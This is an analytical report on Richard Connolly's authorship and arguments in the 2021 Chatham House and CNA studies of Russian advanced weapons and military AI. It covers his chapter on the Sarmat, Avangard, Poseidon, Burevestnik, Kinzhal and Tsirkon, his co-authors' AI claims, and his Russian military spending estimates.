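# Richard Connolly's part in the 2021 studies of Russian advanced military technology and AI

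## Who wrote what in the 2021 studies, and was Connolly an author of CNA's?

Richard Connolly is a specialist on the Russian economy who also works on Russia's defence industry. In May 2021 CNA, a US research centre that works for the Navy and other defence agencies, published *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published *Advanced military technology in Russia*, by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, on 23 September 2021. Connolly and five others wrote the Chatham House report, and his chapter is about new nuclear and hypersonic weapons. He is not an author of the CNA study.

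At the time, Connolly was director of Eastern Advisory Group, a consultancy, and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He had earlier run the Centre for Russian, European and Eurasian Studies at the University of Birmingham and been an associate fellow at Chatham House. Chatham House's biography of him lists his interests as economic policy, industrial development, the defence and energy industries, and the effect of Western sanctions. His most recent books were *Russia's Response to Sanctions* (2018) and *The Russian Economy: A Very Short Introduction* (2020). In 2018 he and Mathieu Boulègue, a research fellow at Chatham House, also published a paper there on Russia's state armament programme, the plan for what the armed forces buy up to 2027. None of these publications or listed interests concerns AI.

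### How the Chatham House report came about

The Russia Strategic Initiative (RSI), an office of US European Command in Stuttgart that commissions research on Russia and hosts talks about it, funded the report. The report carries the usual disclaimer that its opinions are not those of RSI, the command, the Department of Defense or the US government. Chatham House takes no institutional position either, and treats the opinions as the authors' own.

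The project seems to have begun with a Chatham House workshop on Russian military technology, which the Russia Strategic Initiative's *2021 RSI Events Calendar* (2021) lists for 2 March, more than six months before the report came out. The programme, on the APAN site where RSI announces its events, names Boulègue as moderator and lists five speakers. Katarzyna Zysk spoke on research and development, Pavel Podvig on space systems, Samuel Bendett on autonomous systems and robotics, and Margarita Konaev on AI, big data and advanced computer science. Connolly spoke on "Russia's 'new' doomsday systems and their military implication".

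The workshop programme does not mention a later report, but it is safe to infer that the workshop was preparatory. The same five people went on to write Chapters 2 to 6 on the same five subjects, in the same order, and the moderator became the project editor. The subjects were therefore divided from the start, with Connolly covering missiles and Konaev covering AI.

The design also reflects RSI's interests. The organisers asked what Russian technology would mean for military thinking and procurement in the United States and its NATO allies, and Connolly closes his chapter with a section on what the new weapons might mean for those countries. This helps to explain why a study of Russian engineering ends in advice to NATO, but it doesn't make the analysis suspect.

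Three anonymous peer reviewers commented on the whole paper, and James Nixey of Chatham House reviewed the final version. This is reasonable scrutiny for a think-tank paper, but the acknowledgements omit the reviewers' fields, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missile specialist checked Connolly's chapter.

The report appears under two subtitles. The PDF has "Capabilities and implications", while Chatham House's web page for the report, which the institute updated on 2 November 2021, has "Capabilities, limitations and challenges". Both give the same ISBN, so they refer to the same publication.

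### Six authors, seven chapters

| Chapter | Subject | Author | Post in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of military technology and innovation | Mathieu Boulègue | Research fellow, Chatham House |
| 2 | Military research and development | Katarzyna Zysk | Professor, Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies |
| 3 | Putin's "super weapons" | Richard Connolly | Director, Eastern Advisory Group; associate fellow, RUSI |
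| 4 | Space systems | Pavel Podvig | Independent analyst, Geneva |
| 5 | Military robotics | Samuel Bendett | Analyst, CNA |
| 6 | Military applications of AI | Margarita Konaev | Research fellow, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University |
| 7 | Conclusions and policy recommendations | All six | |

According to a note at the end of Chapter 1, each author is responsible for his or her own chapter, but all six jointly wrote and agreed on the executive summary and the policy recommendations in Chapter 7.

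Who wrote a claim therefore depends on where it appears in the report. A claim about a missile's range in Chapter 3 is Connolly's, while a claim about Russian machine learning in Chapter 6 is Konaev's, and Connolly isn't responsible for it even though his name is on the cover. The summary and Chapter 7 both contain passages on AI, and he shares responsibility for those with the other five authors. That is fairly weak evidence of what any one author thinks, though, because an economist can agree to a colleague's paragraph on AI without having done the research behind it.

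The cover lists the names alphabetically (Bendett, Boulègue, Connolly, Konaev, Podvig, Zysk), so their order doesn't show who did what. A citation to "Bendett et al." makes Bendett look like the lead author, but Boulègue edited the project. Page counts are a little more informative. The seven chapters fill 74 pages, of which Connolly's takes up 11, Bendett's on robotics 16, and Konaev's on AI 12.

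### Terms the report uses

*OPK* is the Russian abbreviation for the country's military-industrial complex, the design bureaus, factories and shipyards that develop and make its weapons. It includes the Makeyev bureau, which is developing the Sarmat missile, and the Sevmash shipyard at Severodvinsk, which builds nuclear-powered submarines.

Connolly calls weapons with a range greater than 5,000 km *strategic* and those with a shorter range *sub-strategic*. The distinction depends only on range, so a sub-strategic weapon may still carry a nuclear warhead. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin revealed five major nuclear-capable weapons programmes, soon nicknamed *superoruzhie*, or "super weapons". By this definition the Sarmat, Avangard, Poseidon and Burevestnik are strategic and the Kinzhal is sub-strategic. Connolly adds the Tsirkon, a sub-strategic, ship-launched hypersonic missile (one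 that flies at more than five times the speed of sound), details of which emerged at about the time of Putin's speech.

A *dual-capable* weapon can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Putin described the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as dual-capable. This matters most in a crisis, because a country that detects such a weapon approaching cannot easily know which warhead it carries. Zysk raises this problem in Chapter 2, where she discusses whether hypersonic missiles make nuclear war more likely.

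### The CNA study

Connolly is not among the eight people named on the title page of the CNA study. Jeffrey Edmonds is listed first and Samuel Bendett second, and the other six are Mary Chesnut, Anya Fink, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller.

Other sources are consistent with this. Edmonds and colleagues describe the study as a year's work by CNA's own Russia Studies Program for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up to speed its use of AI. They drew on Russian-language open sources and had already issued more than twenty biweekly newsletters on the subject. Hildebrandt (2021), reviewing the study for the German journal *SIRIUS*, lists the same eight authors and names the same sponsor. CNA's web page for the study lists Edmonds, Bendett and Fink as contacts. When RSI and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center held a briefing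 on the findings on 3 August 2021, the speakers were Edmonds and Bendett (Russia Strategic Initiative, 2021).

Connolly appears in the study as a source, not an author. In an opening section on Russian power, Edmonds and colleagues rely on his estimates of military spending. They take a chart from a paper he wrote for CNA two years earlier and cite Kofman and Connolly's 2019 War on the Rocks article, *Why Russian Military Expenditure Is Much Higher Than Commonly Understood*.

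In their first footnote, Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the opening section derive from, or draw on, a 2020 CNA paper, *Russia's State Capacity in 2030*, which they credit there to "Michael Kofman et al." without naming the other authors. If Connolly was one of them, some of his work may also have entered the study that way. That would not change who is listed on the title page, and the section is background that, they say, does not address AI or autonomy in particular.

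Edmonds and colleagues also cite a Russia Strategic Initiative (RSI) research report, *Russian Defense Industry Analysis*, number 9, from January 2021, without giving an author. Connolly wrote this report. According to RSI's event page for *Russian Defense Industry Analysis #9* (2021), he presented "his Russian Defense Industry Analysis" on 25 March 2021, and the page lists no co-author. The topics were the lessons of the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, Russian defence production in 2020, and military spending in 2020 and beyond. An earlier version of the page has the report attached as issue 9, the first of the 2021 volume, which fits the number and January date in the CNA footnote. He also presented issue 10 on 4 May, according to an RSI notice.

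The series was a regular part of his work for the Russia Strategic Initiative (RSI) that year. A fuller RSI calendar lists eight talks under his name alone between February and September, on subjects such as arms exports and what he called the "Kalashnikov economy". Some entries spell his name "Connelly", so a search for "Connolly" can miss them. These were talks on economics and industry, so they do not count as a second jointly written study. No other multi-author report from 2021 on Russian military technology has been found with his name on it.

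### Where a mix-up could come from

Nobody has traced how Connolly came to be mistakenly credited with the CNA study. The explanation below is an inference from overlaps between the publications.

Bendett is an obvious link between the two studies. He works at CNA, and he is named second on the CNA study and first on the Chatham House report, which lists names alphabetically. A reader following a shortened reference to "Bendett and others, 2021" could easily open the wrong document and then credit one study to the other's authors. RSI is another link. It paid for the Chatham House report, helped host the August briefing on the CNA study and ran Connolly's own talks, so all three appear in a single events calendar.

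Connolly had also written an earlier paper for CNA, the 30-page *Russian Military Expenditure in Comparative Perspective*, dated October 2019. CNA's web page for the paper (CNA, 2019) does not name him, but the document number matches the entry under his name in the 2021 study's references. A reader who remembers Connolly writing about the Russian military for CNA is remembering this paper on military spending, not the 2021 study.

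The idea that Connolly co-wrote the CNA study probably comes from a later report by an institute with a very similar name, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is separate from CNA, though Bendett held a post at both. It published *Assessing Russian State Capacity to Develop and Deploy Advanced Military Technology* (2022) in October 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The CNAS (2022) press release credits the report to Michael Kofman, Richard Connolly, Jeffrey Edmonds, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Samuel Bendett. Kofman, Edmonds and Bendett also co-wrote the CNA study, and the report's title shares the phrase "advanced military technology" with the Chatham House report. However, the CNAS report is about Russia's nuclear forces up to 2030.

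## What does Connolly's chapter argue about Russia's new weapons?

Connolly argues that the new weapons do not change the nuclear balance between Russia and the United States. He thinks the two shorter-range missiles, the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon, matter more than the rest because they expand what Russia could do in a war without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks Western alarm about them is exaggerated, since Russia is poor at finding and tracking moving targets.

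He makes this case in Chapter 3 of the report by Bendett and colleagues. The chapter is on pages 23 to 33 of the PDF, and Chatham House also published it as a separate web page. He mostly cites Russian news agencies, official speeches and military journals, so many of the speeds and ranges below are Russian claims that no outsider had measured.

### The four strategic systems

The Sarmat is a very heavy, liquid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The Makeyev bureau began work on it in 2009 to replace the Soviet-era Voevoda (NATO's SS-18 Satan), which has much the same role. Connolly identifies two new features, a claimed range of up to 18,000 km and the ability to attack by "fractional orbit", in which the warhead enters orbit and comes down before completing a circuit. This would let it approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding existing warning and defence systems.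 After launch tests in 2020, Russia was preparing flight tests in February 2021 and planned to bring the missile into service in 2022.

The Avangard is a glide vehicle launched on an old Soviet ICBM, the SS-19. An ordinary warhead follows an arc through space that a defender can calculate, whereas the Avangard spends most of its flight in the upper atmosphere and can change course there. Connolly points out that its value lies in manoeuvre rather than the hypersonic speed that commentators tend to emphasise, since it is slower than a conventional ballistic missile. Zysk agrees in Chapter 2 that hypersonic weapons are no faster than existing ballistic missiles, and adds that existing sensors can detect hypersonic weapons for most of their flight.

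Russia put the first two Avangards on duty at the end of 2019. Kristensen and Korda count four by January 2021 in *Russian nuclear forces*, their survey for the 2021 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Connolly reports that officials hoped to equip two regiments by the end of 2027, which he takes to mean 18 to 20 missiles. His figure looks too high, since *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress from the same month as his chapter, also gives two regiments by 2027 but with six missiles each, or 12 in all.

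The Poseidon drone is in effect a giant torpedo. Its small nuclear reactor gives it a practically unlimited range. According to Russian reports, it can travel at about 70 knots and dive to 1 km, deeper than crewed submarines can go. The public first learned of it in November 2015, from photographs of its schematics at a Defence Ministry meeting. Connolly writes that it might also serve as a test bed for other nuclear-powered drones, in a passage that contains one of the chapter's two mentions of AI. In 2021 Sevmash was still building the Belgorod, the first submarine meant to carry Poseidon, with sea trials due that year.

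Connolly says that less is known about the Burevestnik, a ground-launched cruise missile with a nuclear engine, than about Russia's other new weapons. A conventional cruise missile loses range when it flies low, where radar has trouble detecting it. A nuclear-powered one could stay low the whole way and go around air defences. No country had built such a missile, and Connolly doubts that Russia had mastered the miniature reactor. He suggests that the programme may have run into serious trouble since a suspected accident at the Nyonoksa test range in August 2019.

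### Kinzhal and Tsirkon

The Kinzhal is an air-launched version of the Iskander, a ground-launched ballistic missile. A modified MiG-31 fighter releases it at supersonic speed, so the missile starts with the aircraft's speed and height. Its reported range is about 2,000 km from the point of release, and Putin has said it can reach Mach 10 (ten times the speed of sound) and manoeuvre throughout its flight. Connolly does not discuss whether it was in service. Kristensen and Korda list ten of the aircraft, with 2018 as the first year of deployment, and RECNA, a nuclear-weapons research centre at Nagasaki University, also believed that Russia had deployed the missile.

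Russia developed the Tsirkon to strike ships and targets on land. Officials had announced a top speed of Mach 9 and a range of 500 to 1,000 km, but the tests Connolly knew of had reached only about Mach 7 and 450 km. All the launches had been from one frigate, the Admiral Gorshkov.

The Congressional Research Service and RECNA both call the Tsirkon a hypersonic cruise missile, but Connolly doubts this. A "pure" hypersonic cruise missile would use a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed, for its whole flight. He thinks it more likely that a solid-fuel booster lifts the Tsirkon to a great height, from which it skips and glides towards the target and releases a separate warhead. That would make it similar to the Kinzhal. His evidence is fairly thin, chiefly an analogy with the anti-ship version of the older Kalibr missile, which also flies in two stages.

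### What Russia wants the weapons for

Connolly acknowledges at the start of this part of the chapter that the exact functions of the weapons are unclear. He bases the rest of it on inferences from official speeches, Russian military writing and the weapons' designs.

Connolly infers that the strategic systems are mainly for assured retaliation, so that Russia could absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. He traces the need for them to fears in Moscow that future US missile defences might stop Soviet-era missiles, and that long-range conventional weapons, such as those of the US Prompt Global Strike programme, might destroy Russian missiles before launch.

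Russia fears US missile defence even though the United States has no defences that could stop Russia's existing arsenal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon, in its 2019 review of missile defence, said the country relied on deterrence against a Russian attack. But Putin was worried about future defences. In his March 2018 speech, he tied the new weapons to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and warned that unchecked growth in the number of US interceptors would eventually make Russia's missiles worthless. Both points support Connolly's conclusion. If the old missiles could already get through, the new ones protect Russia against later improvements in US defences but change little in the meantime.

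He is less convincing when he says that, apart from the Sarmat, the new strategic systems are not first-strike weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis by Michael Kofman, Connolly's co-author on military spending, that the Avangard could strike missile defences first and clear the way for the rest of Russia's arsenal. The glide vehicle's design does not show which use Russian planners intend.

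Connolly also suggests that Russia might trade some of the weapons away. In February 2021 Russia and the United States extended New START, the treaty that limits their strategic nuclear forces, for five years, and he thought Russia could use the Burevestnik and Poseidon as bargaining chips in talks on a successor. Both were unfinished and might never work, so Russia would lose little by giving them up. He cites no Russian official who proposed this, but Marshall Billingslea, who had been President Trump's arms-control envoy, had a similar idea. Billingslea complained in a tweet that the Biden administration could have demanded an end to both projects in return for the extension. Connolly quotes the word "ridiculous" from the same tweet as an example of Western scorn for such weapons.

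Connolly gives the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon a different origin. Russian planners have long feared a sudden American attack from the air and sea that their conventional forces could not withstand. Connolly thinks Russia wants the means to threaten the United States and its NATO allies with the same kind of strike, as well as better defences, such as weapons to keep aircraft carriers away from the Russian coast.

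His main evidence is a 2019 speech by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. Gerasimov spoke of surprise, hypersonic missiles, and destroying command posts and the launchers an enemy would use against Russia, and he concluded that "to answer a threat we need to create a threat". Articles in Russian military journals describe similar tasks for the Kinzhal, including early strikes on airfields and demonstrative strikes before a war turns nuclear. Connolly adds that the missile may also have been legally attractive because it is launched from an aircraft. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which collapsed in 2019, banned only ground-launched missiles of that range.

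Connolly ranks the two sub-strategic missiles above the strategic systems because they give Russia a new option. Russia could already destroy the United States before 2018, and the Sarmat or the Poseidon would only give it another way to do so. But it lacked a good option between a large conventional war, which it might lose, and a nuclear one. A missile that can quickly hit an airfield or a headquarters with a conventional warhead provides one. Connolly quotes Gerasimov, who said in 2017 that such weapons could let Russia "leave nuclear deterrence in favour of conventional deterrence".

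Connolly's argument is sound as an account of what Russian commanders said they wanted, but by 2021 there was little sign that Russia was moving away from nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its stock of non-strategic nuclear warheads rose slightly during 2020, to about 1,910, largely because the navy was fielding more dual-capable weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes a split among analysts. Some expect Russia to retire short-range nuclear weapons as its conventional ones improve, while others think it intends to keep both and threaten early nuclear use. Connolly's reading is closer to the first group's view, though the Kinzhal and probably the Tsirkon can carry nuclear warheads and would be useful to Russia in either case.

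### What the weapons show about the OPK

Connolly draws three lessons about Russia's military-industrial complex. One is that it gets good value from reviving Soviet designs. The Avangard goes back to Albatross, a late-Soviet research project that Russia resumed after the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Kinzhal is a modest adaptation of an existing missile.

Russia is also good at combining old and new technology. The Kinzhal combined the existing MiG-31 and Iskander to give Russia a new capability, at less cost and risk than a design from scratch. Connolly uses the Tsirkon as another example. If it is not a true hypersonic cruise missile, he argues, its designers found a shortcut to a weapon that is just as hard to deal with in battle. This example is weaker than the Kinzhal because it depends on his uncertain reading of how the Tsirkon works.

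His last lesson is that the OPK keeps producing a wide range of new designs, including autonomous systems, which is the chapter's other mention of AI. He attributes this to a national system of research funding that heavily favours military work over the civilian economy. However, producing new designs does not mean that the weapons are in service. Kristensen and Korda found that Russia had modernised about 81 per cent of its ICBM force by the end of 2020, against a target of 97 per cent announced in 2014. Boulègue, in Chapter 1 of the same Chatham House report, is less positive than Connolly and describes an industry with a limited ability to make genuinely new systems.

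### Can Russia afford them?

Connolly sees no reason to think that Russia cannot afford to sustain this pace of innovation. He relies on comments made in February 2021 by Sergey Ivanov, defence minister from 2001 to 2007. According to Connolly, Ivanov said that during his time as minister the super weapons took about a fifth of the research and development (R&D) budget within the annual defence order, the state's yearly contract for military equipment. The R&D budget grew considerably afterwards, so Connolly concludes that developing these weapons is unlikely to have crowded out other systems.

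His source is a report by the news agency RIA Novosti. The Russian defence magazine *New Defence Order. Strategy* carried another account of Ivanov's remarks, taken from the state news agency TASS. In that account, Ivanov gave the spending as 10 to 20 billion roubles a year for ten years, not as a share of the R&D budget, and called it "almost imperceptible expenses". The two versions are compatible if the whole R&D budget was then between 50 and 100 billion roubles.

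Later figures support Connolly's point about growth. According to UNIAN's *Russia to spend almost $5 bln on development of new weapons*, a deputy defence minister put planned R&D spending at 270 to 290 billion roubles, when the 2015 defence order stood at 1.8 trillion. Ivanov's 10 to 20 billion would have been between 3 and 7 per cent of the planned R&D spending.

But early research is the cheap part of a weapons programme. Ivanov left the ministry in 2007, two years before work on the Sarmat began and about eight before the Avangard's first run of successful tests. His remark therefore does not cover the Sarmat, and covers very little of the flight testing, production, new silos or the submarines meant to carry the Poseidon. He was also a former minister praising programmes he had helped to start.

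Most of the money goes to production. In January 2020 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that about 68 per cent of that year's defence order of 1.5 trillion roubles would buy new weapons and 19.4 per cent would pay for repair and modernisation, as quoted in Interfax's *Some 68% of 1.5-trln-ruble govt defense orders...* (2020). That leaves less than 13 per cent, or roughly 190 billion roubles, for everything else, including R&D.

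Russia's previous generation of missiles shows how costs can climb once production starts. Julian Cooper, writing for SIPRI, estimates that spending on new strategic nuclear weapons, including R&D, rose from 48 billion roubles in 2010 to 253 billion in 2016. He thinks the expensive Bulava and Yars missiles probably explain why this spending grew as a share of the defence order. His figures are rough, because Russia classifies most of this spending and he had to work from a few published shares.

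There is also some direct evidence against Connolly's claim. In March 2018 an unnamed source in the defence industry told TASS that Russia could not afford both the Avangard and another new missile, the Rubezh, under the armament programme that runs to 2027, so the government had chosen the Avangard and frozen the Rubezh, along with the Barguzin, a missile launched from trains. An unnamed source had earlier told TASS that the Sarmat and the Rubezh were given priority over the Barguzin because money was short. TASS had no official confirmation of the 2018 story, but the Congressional Research Service also lists the Rubezh and the Barguzin as reportedly postponed. Connolly doesn't mention either missile.

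The Rubezh was already well advanced, since a Russian general had promised in 2013 to start deploying it the following year, so the Avangard mainly displaced its purchase. This is consistent with Connolly's narrower claim that development costs did not stop Russia from designing other weapons, although the Barguzin, which was still in early testing, counts against that claim. The broader claim that the whole effort is affordable needs better support than Ivanov's remark.

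Connolly had supplied some of that support three years earlier. In *Russia's New State Armament Programme*, Connolly and Boulègue (2018) calculated that the programme to 2027, worth about 19 trillion roubles, was smaller than its predecessor after adjusting for inflation. Russia could come close to funding it even with growth of 2 per cent a year and military spending at 4 per cent of GDP. They also warned against taking such totals literally, because spending under the previous programme had been on course to reach only about 13.5 trillion of the planned 19 trillion.

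### The kill-chain argument

Connolly argues that the Kinzhal and Tsirkon are the most important of the new weapons, but he judges that Russia's network for targeting them is underdeveloped. A missile is the last link in a kill chain, so satellites, aircraft, ships or radars must first find the target, follow it and pass its position to the launcher. Without a better network, a faster missile may be little more likely than an older, slower one to destroy an aircraft carrier.

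A simple calculation, which is not Connolly's, illustrates the point. Suppose a carrier is moving at 30 knots, and the report of its position is 30 minutes old when the missile is launched. The ship has already moved about 28 km. The missile then has to fly 450 km, the distance of the Tsirkon tests. At Mach 2.5 this takes about ten minutes, in which the ship moves another 9 km. At Mach 7 it takes about three and a half minutes, and the ship moves another 3 km. The faster missile therefore reduces the distance the ship moves between the report and the missile's arrival only from about 37 km to 31 km.

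Fresher information would help far more. If the report were five minutes old, the ship would have moved only about 14 km by the time the slower missile arrived, and about 8 km for the faster one. Speed starts to make a real difference once the tracking is good, which is why Connolly says the limit holds only as long as the weak link persists.

The calculation leaves out the missile's own seeker, which can search for the ship near the end of the flight, and any course corrections sent during the flight. It also leaves out the ship's defences. If a Mach 7 missile finds the carrier, the crew has much less time to shoot it down, so speed could raise the chance of a hit even when tracking is poor. Connolly does not weigh this advantage against the weakness in tracking. He also cites no source for his judgement that the network is underdeveloped, although much of his argument depends on it.

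Connolly notes briefly that fixed targets are "another matter". An airfield does not move, so even a months-old report of its location is still accurate. The attacker therefore gets the full benefit of a fast missile and needs far less from the kill chain. Many of the targets that Russian officers had in mind for these missiles are fixed, including airfields, missile-defence sites and permanent command posts. The weakness that Connolly identifies therefore protects ships and mobile launchers but does much less to protect NATO's bases.

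### His advice to Western planners

Connolly thinks Western reactions to Russian weapons swing between panic and contempt, and he recommends a measured response. He says NATO countries should avoid building matching weapons. Russia designed the new systems as fairly cheap ways around American strengths. The strategic ones are meant to evade missile defence, and the sub-strategic ones are meant to offset US power in the air and at sea. The United States does not face the same problem, so copying the weapons may waste money. He suggests it may be wiser to invest in disrupting the command, communications and surveillance networks that the missiles depend on. All six authors repeat this advice in Chapter 7.

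The advice works best against a Tsirkon aimed at a ship, because the missile is useless if Russia cannot find the ship. It helps less against a Kinzhal aimed at an airfield, where NATO would also need to disperse its aircraft, harden its bases or intercept the missile. Connolly also does not discuss the danger that, if NATO followed his proposal, Russia might take an attack on its command networks as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

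## How much of what the studies say about Russian AI comes from Connolly?

Very little of what the studies say about Russian AI comes from Connolly. In the report by Bendett and colleagues, he mentions AI in two sentences, and Konaev, Bendett and Zysk make the substantial claims about it. His contribution to the CNA study is an estimate of Russian military spending, which isn't about AI but can affect how a reader judges the cost of a Russian AI programme.

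### The two sentences in Chapter 3

Connolly ends his account of the Poseidon by drawing on a 2019 article by Dara Massicot and Edward Geist, who had both written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They suggest that drones developed with the Poseidon as a test bed might outrun any crewed submarine and stay at sea for months or years. Connolly adds, quoting them, that with enough progress in AI or underwater communications, the Poseidon could "inaugurate an ominous new era of autonomous undersea warfare".

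The condition in that sentence is hard to meet. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so an operator cannot easily steer a drone that is deep underwater and thousands of kilometres away. Either the drone has to make more decisions itself, with the help of AI, or engineers have to find a better way to send it orders. Connolly does not explain this or estimate how close Russia was to either solution. He also does not claim that the Poseidon uses AI. He calls it "autonomous", but explains the word as meaning crewless.

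The other sentence is in his discussion of the OPK. He lists "new autonomous platforms and systems utilizing AI" among the designs that Russian bureaux and manufacturers regularly produce. He doesn't name any such system, cite a source or say whether the ones with AI work.

### What his co-authors claim

Konaev's main conclusion is that Russia "does not need to be an AI superpower" to use AI against the United States and NATO. She thinks Russian strategists want AI mostly to strengthen what their forces already do, and she singles out electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's radios, radars and satellite links), unmanned systems, and information and cyber warfare.

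Konaev is frank about Russia's weaknesses. In a paper she co-wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, she reports that US researchers published 58 times as many machine-learning papers as Russian researchers between 2010 and 2018, and 42 times as many on computer vision. The count leaves out secret military research, but the gap is far too big for population to explain, since the United States has little more than twice as many people as Russia. She also describes a small private AI sector, trouble keeping skilled staff, and a civilian technology industry that relies heavily on semiconductor equipment from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

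Konaev's best example of AI in use is the Bylina, an electronic-warfare system. According to the news reports she cites, it finds targets such as radars and communications systems, decides how to suppress them and which jamming stations to use, and sends the orders automatically. Observers spotted it in the Donbas region of Ukraine in the summer of 2018. In April 2020 the newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that the defence ministry planned to deliver it to military units by 2025, and quoted experts who thought it could make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient. This is weak evidence of advanced AI, because a program with fixed rules could do much of what the reports describe. Konaev also cites sceptics who expected no sudden improvement in Russia's AI-enabled jamming.

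Konaev's argument about testing is stronger. In 2018 Russia sent the Uran-9, an armed ground robot the size of a small tank, to Syria, where it repeatedly lost contact with its operators and could not fire properly on the move. She argues that even such failures are useful, because they produce data for training algorithms and give soldiers practice in working with robots. She is more tentative about cyber warfare. In a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the Russian side needed a separate human operator for each substation. Malicious code used in 2016 could find and switch the circuit breakers automatically, but there is no clear sign that it used machine learning, and Konaev writes that it remains to be seen what machine learning would add.

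Bendett covers the robots themselves. He warns that Russian officials use "robotic", "unmanned" and "autonomous" loosely, and that a human operator remotely controlled practically all the systems he describes. Aerial drones were the most advanced. By 2021 they were present throughout the armed forces, although Russia had acquired its first official combat drone, the Orion, only in late 2020. The ministry planned a unit of 20 Uran-9 ground robots to study how to use them. The Vityaz, an underwater robot, reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2020, and one of its developers credited AI for its ability to work alone. But Russia had used only one of its maritime robots, the Galtel, in a combat zone, to map the area around the Syrian port of Tartus.

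Bendett names microelectronics and engines as continuing problems for the industry, but he doesn't say that Russian robots depend on imported parts. Konaev comes closest to that claim, in writing about semiconductor equipment. Bendett's discussion of imports concerns uncrewed boats. The navy was reportedly unhappy with a French model, and Russian firms had begun to offer their own.

Zysk argues that new technology, including AI, had so far changed Russian warfare gradually. Russia was improving its existing forces by adding AI to robots, command systems and surveillance. She does not rule out a more sudden change, especially in how people and machines share decisions. She also describes an episode that shows why the industry's many new designs, which Connolly notes, are poor evidence of military strength. In 2014 the colonel who ran the defence ministry's innovation directorate complained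 that manufacturers had built many robots without asking what the armed forces needed. Zysk concludes that these robots were largely useless. The ministry later began to collect requirements from military commands.

The AI material that the two studies share comes through Bendett. He takes all three of his tables of Russian robots from the CNA study, which he co-wrote. Konaev cites the same study on combat drones but does not cite Connolly in any of her footnotes. Bendett refers readers to Connolly's chapter for details of the Poseidon, and Zysk cites Connolly's 2018 paper with Boulègue among her sources on how Western sanctions slowed Russian modernisation.

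### Where the joint recommendations come from

All six authors agreed on Chapter 7, but much of its wording comes from the individual chapters, so a reader can trace several recommendations to a likely author.

| Point in Chapter 7 | Closest earlier passage | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| NATO should not copy Russian weapons | Chapter 3, with an identical opening sentence | Connolly |
| NATO should target the kill chain | Chapter 3, with the phrase "disrupt and degrade the enabling military infrastructure" in both | Connolly |
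| Combat testing could give Russia better data for training AI | Chapter 6, on the value of test data for new algorithms | Konaev |
| Technical cyber defences will not be enough against AI-enabled information warfare | Chapter 6, in nearly the same words | Konaev |
| Teams of air and ground robots, and deep-diving drones, could become a threat | Chapter 5, in the conclusions | Bendett |

Chapters 3 and 7 both contain the sentence "Western planners should avoid the temptation to match Russian capabilities." The lines after it are almost the same, except that copying the weapons "may be wasteful" in one chapter and "could be wasteful" in the other.

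A small grammatical error in Chapter 7, the joint chapter, suggests that one of its sentences is a shortened version of one in Connolly's chapter. Connolly writes of infrastructure, gives "kill chain systems" as an example, and continues "that give the new weapons such potential". Chapter 7 leaves out the example but keeps the plural verb, which produces "infrastructure that give these systems such potential".

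The joint chapter also broadens his advice. Connolly advised against copying six weapons because the United States did not face the problem they were designed to solve. Chapter 7 advises against replicating a technology merely because Russia is developing it, which could include AI. But Connolly's reason does not apply to AI, because the United States and its allies want better surveillance and faster decisions as much as Russia does. For autonomous systems, the six authors recommend that NATO spread its existing lead across the alliance and protect its systems from attack.

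Chapter 7 also calls for more sanctions on Russian precision engineering and electronic components, which would directly affect AI hardware. This recommendation is closer to what Konaev and Bendett write about Russian electronics than to anything in Connolly's chapter. Connolly had written a book on sanctions, but his chapter doesn't mention them.

### His spending estimate in the CNA study

The chart that Edmonds and colleagues take from Connolly compares two measures of Russian military spending. Kofman and Connolly explain the difference in their article.

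Russia pays for its armed forces mostly in roubles, so any comparison with the United States needs an exchange rate. In 2019 Russia spent about 4.2 trillion roubles, according to SIPRI. At the market rate of roughly 65 roubles to the dollar, that was about $65 billion. But a dollar changed into roubles bought more in Russia than in the United States, because wages and many other costs were lower. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by using the number of roubles needed to buy in Russia what one dollar buys in America. Kofman and Connolly cite the International Monetary Fund's figure of 23.4 roubles, which puts Russia's spending at about $180 billion.

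The last step is to adjust for imports. Russia has to buy foreign equipment at world prices, so cheap labour at home does not make that equipment cheaper. The adjustment changes the total only a little because Russia makes most of its own weapons.

Edmonds and colleagues therefore replace an estimate of about $60 billion for Russian spending with a range of $150 billion to $180 billion. They conclude that the United States, which spent about $700 billion, outspent Russia by roughly four to one, rather than the ten to one of the usual comparison. Their ratio matches the top of the range, and at $150 billion it would be closer to five to one.

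There are good reasons to prefer this approach to market exchange rates, which can make Russian military spending look too small. Kofman and Connolly point out that at market rates Russia seemed to spend about as much as Britain, while it maintained more than a million personnel and bought far more equipment. Market rates can also make spending appear to fall when it rose. According to SIPRI, Russian spending rose by about 24 per cent in roubles between 2014 and 2015 but fell by about 22 per cent in dollars, because the rouble had collapsed.

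### Is the gap due to prices or to a wider definition?

A higher estimate could also come from counting more things as military. SIPRI's figures let us separate the effect of a wider definition from the effect of using PPP. The "national defence" line of the 2019 budget was worth about $46 billion at market rates. SIPRI adds military pensions, the National Guard, the border service and some other spending, which brings the total to $65.1 billion. At PPP, the same total is $166 billion. The wider definition adds about $19 billion, and using PPP adds about $101 billion.

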